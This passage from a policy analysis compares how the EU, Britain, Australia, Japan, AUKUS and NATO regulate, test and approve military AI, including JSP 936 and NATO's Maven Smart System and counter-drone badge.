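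The EU AI Act's military exclusion may not cover general-purpose models. Article 2(3) refers only to AI "systems", while the exclusion for scientific research in the same article covers both "systems" and "models". On that wording, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must evaluate it even if an army then builds it into a military system. It is less clear whether the same applies to a model made only for armies, because the Act also protects each country's powers over national security.

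The Commission's AI Office has separate powers over many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Under the 2026 changes, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, demand access to a system and question staff. If a company obstructs an inspection, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. NATO's review board has no comparable public power, even over NATO's own projects.

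In the United States, most AI lawmaking has been at state level. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues) found in October 2025 that no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models and AI agents. California had just passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

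New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state tells developers exactly which tests to run. A company may comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, although outsiders can read and criticise the plan.

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system, or risk fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

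These laws could also benefit armed forces. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for its own tests. A company selling the same model in Europe should already have evaluated it, but those evaluations focus on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A military buyer would still need to test whether the model can summarise an intercepted message correctly or recognise a damaged bridge.

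### The Brussels effect

If European law changes how companies test AI everywhere, allies may get better-tested products without any NATO standard. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The EU market is too large for many companies to abandon, and making one product to the EU's rules is often cheaper than making separate versions, so companies follow those rules even in countries that never adopted them. Governments may also copy the EU's laws, which Bradford treats as a separate effect.

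Frontier models fit this explanation quite well. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, and the results of a test for dangerous capabilities apply to the model wherever it is sold. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet their duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all American companies, signed it.

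Their signatures do not prove that the EU changed how they test. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act became law. Competition, public pressure and fear of a disaster could explain the same tests. Showing a Brussels effect would require finding a test that a company added because of EU law and then used for models sold elsewhere.

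Companies can also treat Europe as a separate market. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it had withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. A company can disable a feature or change a contract only for European customers. The effect is therefore likely to be stronger for tests of a model than for rules about what users may do with it.

The evidence that governments copy the EU is mixed too. Faveri and colleagues describe Colorado's 2024 law as the first comprehensive American AI law for the private sector. Like the AI Act, it concentrates on high-risk uses. But in Canada a broad AI bill lapsed when parliament was suspended, and the Trump administration revoked President Biden's main order on AI. The EU's delay also gives other governments less experience to learn from.

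The defence exclusion weakens the law's effect on military products, because a company can lawfully sell the border agency a documented version of its detector and the army an undocumented one. But keeping the two versions separate may not be worth the trouble, since the same engineers probably work on both, using the same training data and release procedures. Demand from civilian customers, which helped spread ISO 9000 among American firms, could therefore improve record-keeping for military AI long before NATO agrees on a certificate. That demand is less likely to produce tests for conditions found only in war, such as an enemy disguising its trucks.

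### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

Companies that want to show customers how they manage AI can already have an outside auditor certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, a civilian standard published in December 2023. It requires an organization to decide which of its AI activities the standard will cover, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks and the possible effects on people. The organization then chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems.

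Like ISO 9001, which descends from American and NATO requirements, it is a process standard, so two certified companies could sell detectors of very different quality.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a product complies with the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write new standards for showing compliance, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, is the closest to ISO/IEC 42001, but it concerns a company's legal duties for the products it sells, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves an organization more freedom to set its own objectives.

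Once the Commission accepts a European standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, a product that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. The standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores them must prove compliance another way. This gives the technical committee that writes them considerable influence over how companies test AI, and it makes their delay more serious.

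Defence buyers already rely on civilian quality management, because NATO's quality standards incorporate ISO 9001. There is much less evidence that they rely on the newer AI standards. No defence ministry appears to have published a general requirement for ISO/IEC 42001 or the draft European standards. The European Defence Agency has published a paper on trustworthy AI in defence, but it does not bind national buyers. MRU's *DIGIDEFENCE Assessment Tool* uses the AI Act's categories in a questionnaire for suppliers, but participation is voluntary and, according to the form, does not lead to certification.

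Buyers may be waiting for the market to settle on a standard. Faveri and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and report that companies do not know which to follow. A ministry that chose one too early could burden its suppliers with a certificate that their other customers don't recognise.

NATO's procedure favours civilian standards, since a working group must look for a suitable standard from outside NATO before it writes a new one. If the European standards are finished in time for December 2027, they will be obvious candidates, and many suppliers will already have the documents those standards require. The United States could object to a NATO standard based on EU law, and allies outside the EU would have had less say in its contents. A NATO working group could adopt the parts on records and test methods without the legal duties, then add military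 conditions such as jamming, camouflage and low-altitude flight.

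## Assurance rules in Britain, other allies and smaller groups, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems and NATO's principles set no error limits, so most of the detailed duties for military AI come from defence ministries, which write them into their own policies and pass some on to suppliers through contracts. Britain has published one of the fullest sets, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936.

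A joint service publication, or JSP, is an instruction to the ministry's military and civilian staff. In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. An official who skips a compulsory step breaks policy but not necessarily the law, and the ministry can rewrite the text without asking parliament. The cover note says that many of the supporting tools do not exist yet and describes the document as "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot comply yet are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

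### Who answers for the system and who approves it

JSP 936 would clearly apply if the British Army wanted a vehicle detector like the Dutch one for its scout drones, because it lists object-detection software for reconnaissance as an example of what it covers. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools.

The project must first identify its organization's Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organizations had nominated one, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the UK Hydrographic Office. The executive board of each main organization must send the ministry's second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. When the developers hand the detector to the units that will use it, the developers' senior officer must make sure that someone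 in those units is accountable, and the new senior officer must understand and accept the risk.

These officers make sure that procedures exist and rely on project teams and technical experts for the evidence. They do not test or certify anything, as the UK Ministry of Defence explained in its 2025 report on their work. Large or risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check, but JSP 936 doesn't make either compulsory.

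The team then rates the ethical risk by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. If the rating is minor or moderate, the army can approve the project itself. A major risk goes to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. A severe or critical risk goes to the second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. If serious harm is occurring or imminent, the ministry must halt the system until it can manage the risk.

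Who approves a system depends on its rating for the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This is common practice in risk management, but it gives a team an incentive to be optimistic about its safeguards. A team could lower the rating from major to moderate, and so keep the decision inside the army, by arguing that an analyst will catch the detector's mistakes. If the analyst is overloaded, the safeguard is weak and the wrong person has approved the system.

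### The evidence Britain asks for

JSP 936 goes well beyond NATO's reliability principle on testing. The team must define the conditions in which the detector will work and set performance targets for them. It must then show that the detector meets the targets, with more confidence where failure would be more serious. It must keep separate data for training, checks during development and final verification. A different team uses the verification data, which developers should collect separately where possible.

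The tests must cover the whole range of stated conditions, including their limits and realistic unusual cases. If the army planned to fly its drones as low as five metres, the team would have to test the detector at that height. If the army set a minimum of 100 metres, the team would still have to show that the detector behaved safely below that height, perhaps by warning the analyst not to rely on it.

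After an update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new. This regression testing is meant to catch updates that make a model worse at something it could already do. A British team whose stated conditions included low flights should therefore have caught the Dutch detector's harmful update before release.

Britain doesn't set a maximum error rate either, but teams can use JSP 936 to find one. When AI replaces people or older software, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets still apply, and it may argue that the AI is at least as good overall as what it replaces. If human analysts miss one truck in ten, software that misses one in five would be hard to defend. This comparison requires a measured error rate for the analysts, and armies do not always measure it.

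When the ministry buys robots or autonomous vehicles from the civilian market, the team must also identify what JSP 936 calls the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those of military use, and test how far performance drops. A delivery drone's software, for example, may not have been designed for camouflage or jamming. Any AI the ministry buys must reach the same level of confidence as its own, and if the supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry may have to do the missing work itself.

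### What comes from NATO and what from British safety practice

NATO contributed little to JSP 936. The text quotes a NATO definition of autonomy beside a British one, describes Britain's AI principles as "closely aligned" with NATO's and expresses support for the alliance's Data and AI Review Board. The results of the board's work will inform later editions.

A British government data-ethics team developed Britain's principles with the Ministry of Defence, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The ministry published them in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) eight months after NATO published its own, so the alliance may have influenced the wording.

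The testing duties owe much more to British safety engineering than to NATO's principles. Most of them come from two defence standards, 00-056 for the safety of whole systems and 00-055 for software. JSP 936 also relies on JSP 815, the ministry's safety management policy, which treats evidence as fundamental. These rules predate the AI policy and are revised on their own schedule. The ministry revised the equipment chapter on 1 September 2026, according to the amendment record in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026). A British engineer would probably run much the same tests on the detector if NATO had never adopted any AI principles. This text therefore suggests that NATO's principles fail the third test for a de facto rule, which is that developers test differently because of them.

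### How far Britain has got

The ministry's 2025 report said its use of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Every organization's statement named the shortage of qualified people as a serious problem, and the ministry ranked it as the most significant. Suppliers varied in quality, contract terms were inconsistent, and the ministry saw a risk of duplicated work. A few organizations were not yet using AI. The report was a self-assessment and gave no figures for how many projects the ministry had rated, refused or halted, so an outsider cannot tell how often JSP 936 has changed a decision.

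Officials told the UK Ministry of Defence's outside advisers that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets had to allow for training and technical assurance, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to put the policy into practice.

The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of ethics cards for defence project teams. But in 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for people who build AI. The law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers to treat the handbook as an indication of the evidence the ministry expects. A small company can therefore learn much of what Britain wants, but it cannot do the same for NATO's certificate, which is unpublished.

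### Australia and Japan

Australia and Japan, close American allies outside NATO, have taken different approaches. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply a few broad duties to almost everything the department does with AI. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) focuses on a narrow class of equipment and sets out how to examine it in stages.

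| Country | Legal force | Testing duties | Approving authority | Reference to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministry policy that binds its staff | Tests across the stated conditions, at their limits and after updates, with separate verification data | Depends on the risk, from the organization itself up to ministers | Principles "closely aligned" with NATO's; support for the review board |
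| Australia | Department policy; a treaty requires legal reviews of new weapons | "Robust" testing in proportion to the risk, and reviews after incidents | The Accountable Officer for each stage accepts the risk | None |
| Japan | Ministry guideline for research and development projects | Technical review of high-risk prototypes against seven requirements | Ministry reviewers, including legal experts at the first stage | None in its survey of foreign policies, which covers the United States, France and Britain |

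Australia's policy gives each AI system a named Accountable Officer, who must document the system's risks and limitations, accept them and explain them to the next officer before handing the system over. The officer also chooses how people will control the system, from direct oversight to machines working with other machines. The policy does not explain how to divide test data or which tests to repeat after an update, so how thorough the testing is depends on the officer. The officer could demand everything in JSP 936 or, if hurried, accept far less and still describe the testing as robust.

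Japan first asks whether the AI affects a function that can destroy something. If it does not, the equipment is classed as low-risk. If it does, reviewers check at the concept stage that the system could comply with international and domestic law and that it is not a lethal weapon operating entirely without human involvement. Projects that fail this check are cancelled, while those that pass are classed as high-risk and go to a technical review covering areas including human responsibility, bias, transparency and reliability.

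These choices would affect how the vehicle detector is reviewed. On an unarmed scout drone, it would fall under both the British and the Australian policies. In Japan it would probably be classed as low-risk and escape the technical review, because its output would not control a weapon. But an analyst might pass a wrong report from it to an artillery unit, which would then shell the same place as if the detector had controlled the gun. If the same software picked targets for an armed drone, Japan would examine it closely and could cancel the project before anyone built a prototype. Australia's policy has no stop that firm outside the legal review of weapons.

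Japan's reviews have weaknesses too. The Japan Times pointed out that objectivity is difficult because ministry officials do the screening, and that companies may be reluctant to disclose data they regard as their property. The ministry also feels pressure to keep up with the United States. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that a ministry official warned in September 2026 that cooperation would become difficult if Japan's forces could not match the American military's use of AI. That is a real disadvantage of falling behind, but it gives the ministry a reason to adopt AI quickly rather than test it carefully.

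Australia and Japan did not need NATO to write their policies. Australia drew its principles from its own civilian AI framework and said the policy carries out its commitments from a US-led 2023 declaration and two international summits. Japan built on the same declaration. An appendix to its guideline shows how to check the technical requirements with the "RAI Toolkit". This is apparently the Pentagon checklist that American officials also adapted for NATO, so American methods can reach allies directly, without an alliance standard.

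France, a NATO member, relied on its armed forces ministry's ethics committee, which issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in 2021. According to the Japanese guideline, France opposes research on fully autonomous lethal weapons. This position limits what the forces may build but does not set rules for testing the weapons they do build.

### The European Defence Agency's white paper

EU members have tried to work out a common approach to military AI through the European Defence Agency, which helps their ministries cooperate on equipment. A volunteer working group wrote the agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which does not bind any country. Ten of the paper's 16 listed authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, and three worked for defence ministries, two in Italy and one in Romania. The paper is therefore closer to a proposal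 from suppliers than to an agreement between governments.

The method begins when a ministry is buying a system. Before the main design is final, the team lists the risks and links each to one or more of 45 properties, such as accuracy, robustness and data completeness. Each property needs a measurement. The designers reduce the risks, testers measure whether that worked, and the buyer decides whether to accept the remaining risks. For the vehicle detector, the risk of missing trucks at low altitude might be linked to "generalisation", which is how well a model handles inputs it did not see in training. The team could measure this by testing the detector on images from a new place.

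Engineers test the AI model first on their own computers, then on the hardware that will run it. The second test matters for a small drone because its processor may need a compressed version of the model, which may make different mistakes from the original. The group took this two-stage process from civil aviation.

Among the standards the paper lists are:

- ISO/IEC 22989 for terms and roles, ISO/IEC 23894 for managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing an organization's AI;
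- ISO/IEC 24029 for robustness and the IEEE 7000 series for ethics;
- the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute;
- draft aviation guidance, ED-324/ARP6983, for certifying products that use machine learning;
- NATO's STANAGs and AQAPs, along with British and American military standards, for engineering the system around the AI.

NATO's documents provide the engineering framework, while civilian bodies provide almost everything specific to AI. One exception is the definition of "governability", which repeats NATO's principle nearly word for word.

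The group found that most of the AI standards were general, and many were unfinished. Most work on trustworthy AI covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The standards also barely addressed failures that ruin a mission without injuring anyone, or the shortage of military training data.

The hardest gap concerns how quickly an updated model can be approved. In the paper's example, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with branches overnight, and a fighter's software no longer recognises them. The air force needs to retrain the model before the next day's mission, but repeating the full approval process could take far longer. The group therefore wants "incremental qualification", in which testers check an update in stages and officials weigh the remaining risk against the needs of the mission. It also wants systems to monitor themselves more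 in use, because tests before release will cover less of what can go wrong.

This suits fast-changing AI better than either a yearly certificate or a 30-day deadline, but the paper doesn't specify which tests an air force could safely leave out overnight, which is the difficult part. Its 14 recommendations include a shared register of AI risks, an evaluation framework for general-purpose models, a plan for choosing or writing defence AI standards, and a list of suitable test centres. The agency can already draw on a network of more than 300 military test centres, but the paper does not commit any ministry to accept results from another country's centre.

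### AUKUS and the exchange of AI models

Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. It is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but the three countries also develop AI together. At Upavon in southern England in April 2023, they used British and Australian drones to find and track military vehicles, a task similar to the Dutch detector's. Teams retrained AI models while the drones were flying and exchanged models between countries.

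Later that year, a trial in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attacks. In December 2023, the three defence ministers announced that their P-8A patrol aircraft would use shared algorithms to process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. From September 2024, the United States exempted much defence trade with the other two countries from export licences.

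The Upavon trial showed that one country's model could run on another's drone. This interoperability would have been hard to achieve without common data formats and some trust. But the three governments did not publish error rates, and no public agreement commits any of them to accept another's AI test results.

British policy makes automatic acceptance unlikely. If the British Army wanted to keep an Australian model after such a trial, JSP 936 would require its senior officer to be satisfied that the model met British policy, and to have a statement of ethical assurance for it. The officer could use Australian test results as evidence, but Australian approval would not be enough. The rule is looser when Britain shares its own AI. The officer "should" then be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy.

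Secrecy is another obstacle. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data. A partner may be allowed to run such a model but not to examine the images used to train it.

### Five Eyes guidance on AI security

The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand) have shared secrets for decades. In April 2024 the five countries' cybersecurity agencies jointly published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organizations that use AI built by someone else. It advises them to protect the model's files from theft and tampering, test the model after changes and monitor its behavior in service. It also advises them to fully evaluate a new version's accuracy, performance and security before putting it into use.

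The guidance is voluntary and covers security more closely than performance on a mission. It leaves each user to decide what accuracy is acceptable.

There is no public record of who follows the Five Eyes advice. In British defence, however, JSP 936 requires organizations that develop AI to review current government and commercial guidance and consider applying it, even when it is optional. A British project team can therefore decline to follow the Five Eyes advice only after considering it. This duty is modest, but it links voluntary advice to a binding policy without a treaty.

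### The political declaration and the summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, 58 countries had endorsed it by December 2024. They include Australia, Britain, France and Japan, but not China, Russia or India.

The declaration is not legally binding, yet its ten measures are in some ways more exact than NATO's principles. It calls for methods, data sources and documentation that defence staff can audit, and for tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness". This wording comes from the Pentagon's 2020 principles, and NATO had dropped or replaced it. Under the declaration, countries should also check that updates to a learning system have not weakened critical safety features, and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. There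 are no inspections or penalties, which probably made the stronger wording easier to accept.

The declaration has still had some effect on Australian and Japanese policy, although each country might have written something similar without it. It contains no common test for either policy to copy.

Support has shrunk at a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 backed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's document. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed it, while the United States and China declined.

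The American refusal matters most for NATO. The 2026 text called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing, all compatible with earlier American policy. If the United States would not endorse those in a non-binding document, European allies have little reason to expect it to support a binding NATO test.

### Whether smaller groups agree sooner

Smaller groups have cooperated faster. AUKUS held its first joint AI trial 19 months after its announcement, and the Five Eyes agencies published practical advice on testing updates while NATO's certificate was overdue. These groups started with advantages that NATO as a whole lacks, including a common language and long experience of sharing intelligence.

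Members of smaller groups have not been quicker to accept one another's evidence. Group size also explains less than it seems to, since 58 countries endorsed the political declaration in under two years. Governments agree quickly when they can keep their own tests and the right to refuse a system, whether there are three of them or 58. Even acting alone, Britain took 29 months to move from its AI principles to JSP 936, whose second part it has yet to publish.

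The main advantage of a small group is that its members may use the same equipment in the same conditions. Australia, Britain and the United States all fly the P-8A and drop similar sonobuoys from it, so the Royal Air Force would learn a great deal from an American test of the shared submarine-hunting software. The partners would still have to agree on which waters and submarines the tests should cover and how many missed detections to allow. If any allies accept one another's AI test results soon, it will probably be for a product like this.

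## Shared software and NATO product approval, 2025 to 2026

Allies have a practical reason to compare test results when they fly the same aircraft. When they use the same software, they can also end up following rules they never negotiated, because whoever runs it sets those rules through everyday decisions about access, interfaces and updates.

Suppose Poland wants to connect its own vehicle-recognition model to a NATO command system. The system's operator decides whether Poland may connect and what evidence it must provide. The interface determines what the Polish model can report. Polish engineers must produce a confidence score if there is a field for one. Without a field for flight height, a commander won't learn that the drone was flying at ten metres, where the model may be weak. Whenever the operator installs a new version, Poland has to check that its model still works. Poland could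 refuse these requirements without breaking a law or a STANAG, but its reports would not reach the commander.

NATO acquired a system of this kind in 2025. That year it also began planning marks of approval for tested products, which could affect how products are tested by influencing what members buy.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). The American company Palantir now makes the system. NATO completed the purchase of its own version on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, describes the purchase as one of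 the fastest in NATO's history.

Maven gathers data from separate command systems so that officers can combine intelligence, plan operations and select targets in one place. NATO says the platform supports any AI model, and gives those of the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta as examples. Staff also build their own applications on Maven and had added about 50 by mid-2026.

Maven's main users are the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. In March 2026 an admiral told Janes (2026) that Maven was going into all the operational headquarters. It was already at Brunssum in the Netherlands and due in Norfolk, Virginia, that spring. AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that Maven has more than 10,000 users. NATO's Maven task force, directed by US Army Colonel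 Arnel David, also hopes to offer its data tools to the rest of the alliance.

Companies are already building for the platform. NATO's start-up agency DIANA and the task force received 425 applications and chose ten prototypes to connect to Maven. The selected companies have to make their products work with Maven's interfaces, whether or not a STANAG covers them. It is not public whether they also had to show how often their models make mistakes.

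Software now enforces some of NATO's rules. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave AFCEA the example of a country that supplies a commercial image marked "not for targeting". Maven can keep that image out of the targeting process, so an officer no longer has to notice and remember the restriction. This is stronger enforcement than a written instruction, but someone has to test it too, for instance by checking that the mark is still attached after software crops the image.

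Shared software can also help bring written standards into use. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that David has said Maven complies with STANAGs 4774 and 4778, which cover security labels and how to attach them to data. A country that connects to Maven may have to use the labels even if it had put off implementing them.

### What is public about Maven's testing

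On 26 June 2026 an NCIA official told NATO's military headquarters that Maven had reached full technical operational capability four days earlier and met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it to operate on the classified network.

The first approval means the software does what the command ordered. Neither the requirements nor the test results appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either approval set a limit on AI mistakes, such as how often a language model may give the wrong location for an enemy unit.

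NATO says it tested Maven "extensively" in the year before June 2026, including in exercises. It gives details only for Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where it tested "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". Those functions appear to help staff run an exercise by writing events and playing the enemy, so testing them would show little about whether Maven's models can find real targets. An official had earlier told Janes that, for technical reasons, Maven would not be officially tested alongside other systems at NATO's 2025 interoperability exercise, but the official hoped it would have a bigger role in 2026.

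Because NATO can change the models, an approval of the platform in June is weak evidence about a model added in December. NATO may well test each new model, but it has not published a procedure for this. The overdue certificate from the Data and AI Review Board would be an obvious place to include one.

### The strike on a school in Minab

American forces use their own version of Maven. According to press reports cited by AFCEA, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

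Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

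Both accounts could be true. If a database wrongly listed a building as military, software that displayed the entry would have worked as designed and still misled its user. An assurance case for the whole system would have to treat old data as a hazard and show what stops it from reaching a target list.

The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, which data it drew on or what the person who approved the strike saw. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

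NATO runs a separate installation of Maven, so the strike is weak evidence of how well NATO's version works. The strike still shows how little outsiders can learn about Maven's assurance, even after a disaster. When talking about connecting forces, Lubecke cited the system's "combat-proven track record" as a reason for bringing it to NATO, but such a record cannot replace published error rates.

### Who controls an update

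David told AFCEA that NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls all updates to Maven. A Palantir representative said NATO also owns the software. If so, Palantir cannot change the system without NATO's consent, which addresses one of the main objections to relying on an outside supplier.

Control over installation is only useful if NATO has people who can find out what each new version of Palantir's software does differently. The task force had eight members in mid-2026 and planned to double in size. Other NATO staff may do much of the testing, but a national army that connects to Maven depends on both groups to notice faults that affect its data.

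Some allies are looking for alternatives. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for replacing Palantir's products within two years. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026, and French general Patrick Justel asked whether his country should "adopt Maven blindly". If several large allies choose different systems, NATO will need written standards to connect them, and Maven's interfaces will matter less as a de facto rule.

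Allied leaders have committed to more shared software but have not settled who will control it. In the declaration from their Ankara summit on 8 July 2026, they announced that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models" (NATO, 2026). The declaration does not mention testing those models.

### The American architecture for drones

The United States has a candidate for the common software on allied drones, which the think tank ECFR calls the Government Reference Architecture. ECFR describes it as open-source software that lets drones from different manufacturers run on one foundation. It probably means the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, one of two such architectures that the US Air Force published in July 2026, according to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026). The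 US Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* calls both of them technical standards. A standard specifies how the parts of a system connect, but the programs themselves may still be secret.

The case for adopting it is strong. A manufacturer that controls all of a drone's software can make customers return to it for every improvement. The American architecture separates the AI pilot, which decides how to carry out a mission, from the flight software that keeps the aircraft in the air. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes how Anduril's YFQ-44A drone switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a flight. A small ally could use the same approach to replace a poor AI pilot without buying new drones, and a small software company could sell to several air forces.

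The separation could also make updates cheaper to test, because engineers would not have to repeat every check on the flight software. But an AI pilot can steer towards the wrong truck even when the aircraft works properly, so each new AI pilot needs its own tests with that drone's camera. The mid-air switch showed that two programs could use the same interface, but not that they would choose the same target.

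ECFR has three objections. Developers at two European drone manufacturers told it that the United States had not disclosed large parts of the source code. Without that code, a European army could not check what the software can do on its drones or adapt it freely. Two companies are a small sample, and both may have a commercial interest in a European alternative. The interviews took place in May and July, so at least some came before the air force's publication. Still, a published standard does not necessarily include the code.

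The second objection is export control. American arms export rules cover parts of the architecture, so the US government could limit whom a European manufacturer sells its drones to. Ukraine faced a similar problem when American rules on data and planning software restricted its use of British and French missiles.

ECFR's last objection is that the US Air Force manages the software's integration, updates and distribution. Even if allies could read all the code, the Air Force would decide which changes entered the official version, and everyone else would have to test against that version.

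The think tank proposes that all participating governments see the code, and that an independent multinational body certify, manage and distribute it. Its model is Linux, the open-source operating system that many companies adapt but none controls. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine to build their own architecture, which it admits would be expensive. Drone software companies might then have to pass two sets of tests, as Microsoft did when the Orange Book and ITSEC were both in force.

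A multinational certifier would solve the custody problem better than the safety problem. It could confirm that nobody had tampered with the common code and that an AI pilot connected to it correctly. It would learn much less from code about how a trained model will behave, because the behaviour comes largely from training data. Nobody would have found the Dutch detector's weakness at low altitude by reading its program. To judge safety, the certifier would also need test images, error limits and the power to refuse a model.

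### The 24-month plan and the innovation badge

NATO's other route to common rules is to approve finished products. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which allied leaders endorsed in June 2025, generally allows 24 months from identifying a need to putting a new product into service. Market research should take about three of those months, and testing and integration about 12. NATO wants officials to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks", though products must still comply with its Principles of Responsible Use.

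NATO says the plan will make new products less risky to buy by "creating NATO standards of approval that build trust". The main instrument is the NATO Innovation Badge, which is for products that have done well in a recognised test centre or exercise. In UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026), a NATO official called the badge "an assurance level by a trusted party" and compared it with the Common Criteria for computer security. The official stressed that it is not a certification.

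The first badges are for systems that defend against drones. Testers score each system from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a border, because a system that works well at an airbase may be useless on a moving lorry. Six countries run NATO's test ranges, and observers from one range are meant to attend tests at another so that all the ranges use the same method. This is a sensible way to build trust between allies without testing every product in one place.

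NATO planned to award the first badges in September 2026, once members had agreed on how to run the scheme. No award appears to be public as of early December.

### What "NATO-tested" means so far

In July 2026 NATO promised a marketplace of counter-drone systems that would be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible, and available for purchase". The marketplace opened on 5 November with 16 systems from five companies, and members can order from it without holding another tender. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) reports that NCIA will manage the 18-month contracts.

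NATO set its purchasing procedure before standardized testing began. In May, Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said the alliance had defined nine uses and would choose, for each, the best-value system and the cheapest one that met the technical requirements. NATO planned to test them all by standard procedures in September, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations* (2026). Palestini said those tests would give buyers "reasonable assurance" of performance.

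*Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the systems on sale as tested and verified for particular uses. All 16 had already been used in allied countries and Ukraine, which is evidence that they work in some settings. But NATO does not appear to have published the test that each one passed, or any scores, so buyers have no public definition of "NATO-tested" to check. NATO has set aside €3.1 million for members and its own commands to test the systems further.

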